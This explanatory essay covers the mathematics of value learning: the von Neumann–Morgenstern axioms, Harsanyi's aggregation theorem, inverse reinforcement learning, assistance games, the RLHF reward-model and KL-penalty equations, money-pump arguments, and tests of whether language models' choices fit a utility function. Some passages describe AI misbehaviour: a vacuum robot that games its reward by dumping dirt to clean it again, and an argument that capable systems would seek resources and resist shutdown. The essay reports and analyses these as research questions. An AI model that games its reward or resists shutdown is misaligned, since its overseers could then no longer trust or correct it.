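# Utility axioms, welfare aggregation and value learning in AI: what the formal results show and where human data break them

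## What is assumed when an AI system is built to learn and serve people's values?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people intend and value. "Value" is a loose word, and engineers need something a computer can maximise. Most of the field has taken its answer from economics and decision theory: people's preferences show their values, numbers can represent those preferences, and a machine that makes the numbers large serves the person. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the "preferentist" approach. They dispute it but carefully list its assumptions, and they find two or more of these in most approaches to alignment.

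Building an AI system to learn and serve people's values involves a chain of assumptions. The first is that a person has preferences over the things that may happen. The second is that a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent those preferences. The third, needed when a system serves several people, is that some rule can combine their utility functions into one objective. The fourth is that a learning algorithm can recover that objective from what people do and say. The last is that a system trained to score highly on the objective will do what those people want. The steps don't always follow this order, since the standard method for training chatbots does the learning and the combining in a single operation.

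### Preferences, utilities and groups

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, which one a person ranks higher, if either. Suppose Ana is considering a trip to another city, and ranks the train above the coach and the coach above staying at home. Her preference relation has three entries: train over coach, coach over home, and train over home. It does not record how much better the train is.

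Choices seldom have guaranteed outcomes, so the theory also needs options that involve chance. It represents these as lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, a standby ticket might put Ana on the train with probability 0.7 and leave her at home with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the train has a utility of 10 for Ana, a certain seat on the coach 6 and staying home 0, the ticket's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. This is more than the coach's 6, so she takes the ticket if she ranks options by expected utility. If the chance of a seat on the train were only 0.5, the ticket's expected utility would be 5 and she would take the coach. The utilities therefore represent more than her ranking of the three outcomes, because they also determine which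 risks she would accept. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem gives the conditions under which such utilities exist.

Suppose Ben now travels with Ana. His utilities are 4 for the train, 7 for the coach and 5 for home, and we assume for now that they are on the same scale as hers. A social welfare function is a rule that turns many people's utilities into one ranking for the group. One such rule adds the utilities, which gives 14 for the train, 13 for the coach and 5 for home, so the pair should take the train. Another ranks each option by the lower of the two utilities, which gives 4 for the train, 6 for the coach and 0 for home, so the pair should take the coach.

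### Learning an objective instead of writing one

A designer can give a machine its goal by writing a reward function, a formula that assigns a payoff to each situation or action. In reinforcement learning, the system then tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. This has worked well where the goal is easy to state, as with the score of a video game. Where the goal is harder to state, a plausible formula can be wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In other cases, nobody knows how to start writing the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives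 the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings.

Value learning replaces the written formula with an estimate. The designer chooses a kind of evidence about what people want and a statistical model of how that evidence depends on an unknown objective, and an algorithm infers the objective. The designer still has to write the model of how people's behaviour reflects their wants by hand. The method is appealing because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it formally, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note at the start of their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from roughly an hour of human feedback, although it was unclear to them how anyone would write a reward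 function for a backflip.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated it in 2000, starts from a record of behaviour and looks for the reward function the actor was maximising. This requires an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. The strict assumption is that they act optimally. A weaker one, which Tan and colleagues describe as the most common in alignment work, is that they make mistakes, and that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is the choice precision. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably.

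A robot that watches someone make coffee and infers a reward for coffee should not start pursuing coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by modeling the situation as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. They named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but it is now usually called an "assistance game". Only the human knows the parameter θ that determines the reward. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the human acts.

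In the worked example, the human and the robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, but the robot starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that takes this for ordinary expert behaviour infers that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that the human values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. This teaching follows from the shared payoff, so nobody has to program it in.

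Recent work keeps the same structure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot's update depends on the human's whole policy as well as the observed action, since the policy determines how likely each action was. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf an AI system acts. In the version it analyses most closely, the humans first show their individual preferences and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Adding up was also the first of the two rules applied to Ana and Ben.

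### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, uses simpler evidence, people's judgments of which of two things is better. It fits a model to many such judgments and then trains an AI system to score well according to that model. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks, using contractors' comparisons of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on its InstructGPT models, established the standard procedure for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one component of what is now a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, though RLHF still dominates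 the part that deals with preferences.

The recipe starts from a base policy. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its outputs. A language model's policy gives a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts.

Annotators are people who compare or rate model responses to produce training data. The InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

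To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly always it is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y over y′) = σ(β(r(y) − r(y′))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula is the exponential choice rule of inverse reinforcement learning applied to two options. If a clear answer scores 2 and a muddled one scores 1, an annotator picks the clear answer with probability 0.73 when β = 1, 0.95 when β = 3, and 0.5 when β = 0. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Most descriptions of RLHF omit β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

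The reward model is the learned function that supplies r. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single score, such as the 2 and the 1 above. Developers usually build it from a language model, with a small final layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. They train it by adjusting its parameters to make the logistic loss as small as possible on average over all comparisons:

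loss = −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

With β = 1 and a gap of 1 between the scores, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. The scores that minimise the average loss are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. If 100 comparisons of the same two responses split 73 to 27, the average loss is lowest when the gap is log(73/27), which is very nearly 1. The formula then predicts that the higher-scored response will be chosen 73 per cent of the time.

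Christiano and colleagues also let annotators call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, which excluded the pair from the data. Their fitted model also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answered at random.

The last stage trains the policy. The system generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this would carry the policy far from its starting point, towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty. The policy π is trained to maximise

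average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by −λ turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_base) − r/λ. Let Z(x) be the sum, over all responses, of π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). The quantity to minimise then equals the KL divergence between π and a reweighted version of the base policy, minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the reweighted one:

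π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its base probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| λ = 5 | 24.7% | 50.5% | 24.8% |
| λ = 1 | 47.1% | 43.3% | 9.6% |
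| λ = 0.25 | 95.6% | 4.4% | under 0.1% |

The scores have little effect when the penalty is heavy, but when it is light, a one-point gap gives A almost all of the probability. Actual training only approximates this optimum. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, rearranges the same equation to express r in terms of the policy, substitutes that into the Bradley–Terry formula, and fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

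The symbol for the penalty weight λ varies between authors. Lambert uses β, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses τ, and Halpern and colleagues use β for 1/λ.

### One reward function, many annotators

The mathematics of RLHF describes how to estimate one set of preferences. Christiano and colleagues refer to "a human overseer", and say that a reward function generates preferences if the overseer prefers whichever clip has the larger total reward. The r in the Bradley–Terry formula has no subscript for the person who chose.

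The data come from many people. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, whose judgments OpenAI kept out of training, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The contractors were also not the people the model would serve. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer from the text what each customer had wanted.

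The pipeline pools all these answers and fits one score per response. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of a common truth, though the fitted scores can also be read as the result of a vote, close to a voting rule called the Borda count. The earlier 100 comparisons, which split 73 to 27, could come from one person who prefers the first response but chooses the other by mistake about a quarter of the time, or from 100 people who make no mistakes, 73 of whom prefer the first response and 27 the second. The loss and the resulting reward model are the same in both cases.

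## When do preferences amount to a utility function, and must a rational agent have one?

Ana's utilities of 10 for the train, 6 for the coach and 0 for staying at home were assumptions. An observer can't see these numbers directly and can at most find out which options she would choose over which others, including options that involve chance. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what conditions such preferences must meet for numbers of this kind to represent them.

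### The four axioms

Their conditions, the VNM axioms, concern a person's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the person ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the person ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then they rank X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the person prefers X to Y, they also prefer "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any Z and any p above zero.
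- Continuity: if the person ranks X above Y and Y above Z, there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between Y and "X with probability p, otherwise Z".

Suppose Ana prefers the coach to staying at home, and is offered two tickets that depend on a coin flip. Both give her the train on tails. On heads, the first gives her the coach and the second leaves her at home. Independence requires her to prefer the first ticket, because the two differ only on heads, where she prefers what the first gives her. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for a gain. Someone who would never risk death for any convenience violates continuity, but that person could not even cross a road to buy a newspaper, since crossing carries a small risk of death.

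Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, states continuity in this form. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, require only that a large enough chance of X is preferred to Y and a small enough chance is not. The indifference point then follows from the axioms taken together. They also mention the often unstated assumption that a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery with the same overall chances.

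By the VNM theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes whose expected value ranks every pair of lotteries as the person does. It is easy to show that preferences represented by such a function satisfy the axioms. Ranking lotteries by expected value makes preferences complete and transitive because numbers are ordered. Mixing the same Z into two lotteries, as the independence axiom does, multiplies the gap between their expected values by p, so the mixture containing the better lottery still has the higher expected value. Proving the converse requires constructing u from the preferences.

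### Building the utilities

A utility function can assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, which for Ana are the train and staying at home. The utility of any other outcome is then the chance of the train, with home otherwise, that makes her indifferent between the gamble and that outcome. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 0.6 for the coach and 0.3 for a night bus, those are their utilities.

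Lottery L gives Ana the coach or the night bus with equal probability. Independence lets us replace each prize with the gamble she finds equally good. The coach becomes a 0.6 chance of the train and the night bus a 0.3 chance, so her overall chance of the train is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. This is also the expected utility of L. Lottery M gives her the train with probability 0.2, the night bus with probability 0.4 and home with probability 0.4. It reduces to a 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32 chance of the train.

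Both lotteries are now gambles between the train and staying home, and Ana must prefer the one with the higher chance of the train. We can match their outcomes so that both give her the train with probability 0.32 and both leave her at home with probability 0.55. In the remaining 0.13, L gives her the train and M leaves her at home. She prefers the train to home, so by independence she prefers L. The same steps work for any pair of lotteries.

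The scale can also include an outcome better than the old best. Suppose Ana would be as happy with the ordinary train as with a 0.8 chance of a first-class seat and a 0.2 chance of staying home. First class then has utility 1/0.8 = 1.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A similar calculation gives a negative utility to an outcome worse than home.

These utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0, where the earlier ones were 10, 6 and 0. Both sets are correct. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant, a positive affine transformation, does the same to every expected utility and so leaves the ranking of lotteries alone. Utilities of 15, 11 and 5 would also do. No other kind of change will. Ana is indifferent between the coach and a 0.6 chance of the train, so any function v that represents her preferences must satisfy v(coach) = 0.6 × v(train) + 0.4 × v(home). Once v has values for the train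 and home, it has no freedom left:

v(x) = v(home) + (v(train) − v(home)) × u(x)

Squaring the original utilities, by contrast, gives 100, 36 and 0. This keeps the order of the outcomes, but a standby ticket with a 0.5 chance of the train now has an expected utility of 50, more than the coach's 36, although Ana prefers the coach.

Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful, because on every permissible scale the step from coach to train is two thirds of the step from home to coach. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so the theorem gives no meaning to the claim that Ben values the coach more than Ana does. Hänni also stresses that the theorem is purely about behaviour. A person who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising u, but need not have any notion of utility.

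The theorem takes probabilities as given, which is easier to justify for a roulette wheel than for a rail strike. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive the probabilities from preferences too. Suppose Ana can choose between £20 if there is a strike tomorrow and £20 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If she is indifferent when 25 of the balls are red, she treats the strike as having a probability of 0.25, provided that £20 is worth the same to her with or without a strike. Savage's axioms guarantee a supply of events fine enough to replace the urn. They also imply that all such comparisons agree with a single probability distribution, and that there is a utility function to go with it.

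### Money pumps

None of this shows that anyone should obey the axioms. The best-known argument for obeying them is that people who violate them will lose money. Suppose Carl prefers a concert to a play, a play to a film, and a film to a concert, and would pay £1 to swap a ticket for one he prefers. He has a film ticket, and a trader makes him three offers.

| Offer | Carl hands over | Carl receives | Paid so far |
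|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | film ticket and £1 | play ticket | £1 |
| 2 | play ticket and £1 | concert ticket | £2 |
| 3 | concert ticket and £1 | film ticket | £3 |

He prefers what he gets to what he gives up at every step, but he ends with the ticket he started with and £3 less, and the trader can then repeat the same trades.

The usual reply, which Dougherty (2013) calls the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, is that Carl might see this coming. Suppose he knows all three offers in advance and knows that refusing one ends the trading. He can tell that he would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave him with the film ticket. He prefers the play ticket he already has, so he refuses the second offer. He accepts only the first offer and pays £1 for a ticket he likes better, so he isn't exploited even though his preferences are still cyclic.

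But looking ahead does not protect Carl from every trader. Suppose a trader offers him the concert now for £1. If he declines, he can have the play for nothing, and if he declines that too, he can choose freely between the concert and the film. Carl reasons backwards. At the last step he would take the film, so at the middle step he would take the play, which he prefers to the film. The first step is therefore a choice between the concert for £1 and the play for nothing, and he pays £1 for a concert he could have had free by waiting. Other versions of the argument offer all the trades at once, so there is nothing to foresee, but Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that the standard objections have counterparts there.

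A similar argument supports independence. Dana prefers £50 for certain to a 60 per cent chance of £100. But if a coin must land heads before she gets anything, she prefers the chance of £100 to the £50. Many people reverse their preferences in roughly this way, most famously in the pattern described by economist Maurice Allais. Suppose Dana holds a ticket that pays £50 on heads. Before the toss, she pays a trader £1 to swap it for a ticket that gives her the 60 per cent chance of £100 on heads. If the coin lands tails, she is £1 worse off than if she had kept her original ticket. If it lands heads, she pays the trader another £1 to swap the gamble for a certain £50, which leaves her £2 worse off.

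Dana could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first. But then she would pay £1 to bind herself to the gamble in advance, when she could get the same thing free by resolving to take it and following through. Critics of the argument say she should do that. Its defenders answer that once the coin has landed heads, only what can still happen should matter to her choice. The dispute over independence comes down to that premise, which is normative rather than mathematical.

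### Must a capable AI system maximise expected utility?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long used considerations like these to predict what advanced AI will be like. He argues that if no set of probabilities and utilities fits a system's decisions, then in some of them it gives up things it wants for nothing. Whatever process makes systems more capable will tend to remove such waste, so a highly capable system should look like an expected-utility maximiser, at least to people less capable than it is. People who accept this argument usually add that such a system would probably seek resources and resist being shut down, since both help with almost any goal.

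Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that the conclusion is too weak to support the worry. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. For a robot that only twitches, that function can assign 1 to every history in which the robot twitches as it in fact does, and 0 to all others. Even Carl's trades fit a utility function if going round the circle can itself have utility. The prediction rules out behaviour only if utility depends on something narrower, such as money, resources or the state of the world at the end of a task. Systems built to get things done may well care about outcomes of that sort, but this is a claim about how people build and train them, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

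The philosopher Elliott Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, the claim common in AI safety writing that theorems show any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems people cite and found that none of them shows this. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept bets that lose whatever happens, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern domination, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

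The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rest on assumptions one can deny. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a money pump for each VNM axiom. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on it.

An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a strict preference in two ways. The first is indifference. An agent indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. The second is a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. In Thornley's example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

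In the money pump for gaps, which Gustafsson takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, an agent can either take the egg and a dollar or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album, so it may move on. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then take the egg and end up a dollar worse off than if it had taken the first offer.

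But nothing forced the agent to do this. Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has passed up the egg and the dollar takes the album. The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows what choices are coming and reasons backwards from them. An allowed option always remains, because such an agent would not move on if every later option were worse than something it was giving up. A forbidden option is also never strictly better than an allowed one, because by transitivity the allowed option would then be worse than the one turned down, and so forbidden too.

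Some critics thought the dispute was only about a word, since there are results showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of loss has a certain kind of consistency, and people may call these coherence theorems. That is fair, but the disputed prediction requires a result that covers completeness. Another reply was that an agent with a gap in its preferences has no reason to object to a swap across the gap, so a trader can always use it to complete a losing cycle. The policy gives the agent a reason to object, though it makes the agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson's defence rules out such policies, using the same premise about the past that the argument for independence needed.

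A subtler objection is that an agent which has turned down the egg and the dollar, and from then on always takes the album over the egg, behaves just like one that has acquired a preference for the album. In that case, its preferences become more complete as it trades, but I wouldn't yet conclude that it ends up with a single utility function.

The gap in the agent's preferences closes only for options it has already turned down. If someone offers it a new choice between the album and the egg, it still prefers neither.

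The critics' most practical challenge was to describe a capable, economically useful system that would plausibly have such gaps. Some researchers would like to build one. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog essay on Gustafsson's book, mentions proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown, which depend on preferences that violate completeness. Training pushes out behaviour that costs reward, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy loses nothing through its gaps. The money pumps therefore give some reason to expect capable systems to avoid cycles, and much less to expect complete preferences. (Several utility functions taken together can represent preferences with gaps.)

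### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Researchers can also test whether the preferences of existing AI systems amount to a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply "A" or "B", and the team asked most questions ten times, with the outcomes in both orders.

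They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 0.8 and each variance is 0.32, the model picks the better outcome with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent of the time.

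The fit improved with the size of the language model. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in less than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were a coin flip. The lottery results are more telling, because the fitted utilities come from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, which need not be related to how it treats risk. Yet in larger models the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its prizes, as the VNM theorem requires.

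Completeness is harder to test this way. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how decisive and consistent a model's choices were, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. Only a test like Thornley's extra dollar would distinguish a gap from indifference. The models also sometimes chose the same letter when the two outcomes were swapped. The team treated this as a way of expressing indifference, and showed that averaging over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting other choices.

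*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raised the related concern that the results of surveys of language models' cultural values may reflect the survey's design rather than the model. Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some such effects. Utilities for GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly when the team translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed the questions within software logs.

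Later experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models choices between investments with different average returns and risks. Transitivity held almost perfectly. But moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse than another could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The ranking stayed fairly stable, and the instability affected actual choices only when the options were nearly equal. This fits the reading of order effects as near-indifference, but it is a problem for calculating expected utility, which depends on the sizes of utility differences.

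Results also depend on the kind of question and on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four VNM axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning first complied more often, while those that answered at once often failed basic requirements. On moral questions, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used twelve sets of short scenarios that varied in severity and option order. Most choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles under the most lenient test, but no model passed a transitivity test in all twelve sets.

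Expected utility also needs coherent probabilities, and the models do worse at these. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5. By its own probabilities, 30p is a fair price for a ticket that pays 50p if it rains, and 25p for one that pays 50p if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets makes 5p whatever the weather. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest guaranteed profit of this kind from models' forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

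Passing such tests would not show that a model's aims are good. Andrews (2026) wants to use them in training, but points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and utilities. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such utilities guide anything beyond answers to questions about preference. They fitted utilities to seven newer models in the same way, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models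 judged the pieces without being told the prize.

Work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is no better than chance. The models were able to do better, since urging them to do well produced work that won 76.8 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but those questions are still about what the model would choose. Other work that Zhou and Ackerman cite found that models' preferences affected their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

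## Must a group's utility be a weighted sum of its members' utilities?

When Ana and Ben disagreed about how to travel, the train had the higher total utility, but the coach had the higher minimum utility. Many people like the rule of maximizing the minimum because it protects whoever does worse. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved a theorem that counts against this rule, and against every other rule except weighted addition, when choices involve chance.

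Suppose outcome A gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, B gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and C gives each of them 0.4. To apply the protective rule to a lottery, we can either find the lower utility in each outcome and average the results (the expected minimum), or find each person's expected utility and take the lower of the two (the minimum of expectations).

| | Ana expects | Ben expects | Expected minimum | Minimum of expectations | Sum |
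|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fair coin: A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fair coin: C or B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The expected-minimum rule ranks C above the coin toss between A and B, because the toss always leaves either Ana or Ben with nothing. But both of them prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. The rule therefore violates the Pareto condition that a group prefers whatever all its members prefer.

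The minimum of expectations ranks the coin as Ana and Ben do, but it violates independence. It ranks C above A, yet the order reverses if we replace each option with a fair coin that gives that option on heads and B on tails. The coin with A scores 0.5, and the coin with C scores only 0.2. The sum satisfies independence and also ranks the coin as Ana and Ben do.

### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, so a utility function uᵢ represents them. The group's ranking of lotteries also satisfies the axioms, so a utility function W represents it. The third premise is Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that

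W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

For two people, the proof can be drawn as a surface. Each lottery is a point on a flat sheet, with Ana's expected utility along one axis and Ben's along the other. A lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise lies on the straight line between the points for X and Y. The surface's height above each point is the group's utility. Two lotteries at the same point are equally good for Ana and for Ben, so by Pareto indifference they have the same height. Because the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, the height for the mixed lottery is p times the height for X plus (1 − p) times the height for Y. The height therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line.

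A surface like this has to be flat. Take three lotteries whose points do not lie on one line. Exactly one plane passes through their three heights. Every point inside the triangle they form is a mixture of the three, so its height is on the plane. For a point P outside the triangle, draw a line from P to somewhere in the middle of the triangle. The heights along the last stretch of this line are on the plane, and the height changes at a constant rate along the whole of it, so the height at P is on the plane as well. The equation of a plane is W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b. (If all the points lie on one line, the heights form a straight line, which also fits the formula, but many pairs of weights will do.)

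Each protective rule fails at a different step. The minimum of expectations gives a surface with a crease where the two people's expected utilities are equal. The expected minimum can assign two different values to the same pair of expected utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both get 1 if a coin lands heads and both get 0 if it lands tails. Each expects 0.5, as with the coin between A and B, but the expected minimum is 0.5 for this lottery and 0 for the other.

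Hänni gives a short proof for any number of people. It treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the group's list is not a weighted sum of the members' lists and a constant list, then it has a nonzero part, w, at right angles to all of those lists. The proof starts with a lottery that makes every outcome equally likely and shifts its probabilities by a tiny positive multiple ε of w. The probabilities still add up to one, because w is at right angles to the constant list. Nobody's expected utility changes, because w is at right angles to every member's list. But the group's expected utility rises by ε times the squared length of w. This contradicts Pareto indifference, so the group's list must be a weighted sum of the members' lists and a constant list.

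### What the weights can be

Pareto indifference does not require a group to prefer what all its members prefer, so it allows negative weights. If A, B and C are the only outcomes, even the expected minimum satisfies it, because the two people are never both indifferent between two different lotteries over them. On these outcomes, the expected minimum equals the weighted sum 2 − 2u₁ − 2u₂, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. Both weights are negative, so a gain to either person lowers the group's utility in this formula.

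If the group ranks X at least as high as Y whenever every member does, no weight needs to be negative, though some may be zero. The group could still adopt Ana's preferences and ignore Ben's. Strong Pareto adds that if at least one of those members strictly prefers X, the group must too. The weights can then all be positive. Suppose a change benefits Ben and affects nobody else. The group would oppose it if his weight were negative and be indifferent to it if his weight were zero, and strong Pareto forbids both.

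Positive weights need not be unique. If Ana and Ben had identical utilities, weights of 1 and 3 would give the same ranking as weights of 2 and 2. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin cite a condition that makes the weights unique: for each person, there must be a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not.

Equal weights need more. Doubling all of Ana's utilities and halving her weight changes nothing, so the phrase "equal weights" is empty until something outside the theorem puts the two people on a common scale. Suppose we can compare their levels of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Scale the utilities so that the group simply adds them, and compare Ana at level w and Ben at level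 v with the reverse:

u_Ana(w) + u_Ben(v) = u_Ana(v) + u_Ben(w)

Rearranging shows that u_Ben − u_Ana is the same at both levels. This holds for any two levels, so the two utility functions differ only by a constant. That constant drops out of every comparison, so we can use one utility function for both people.

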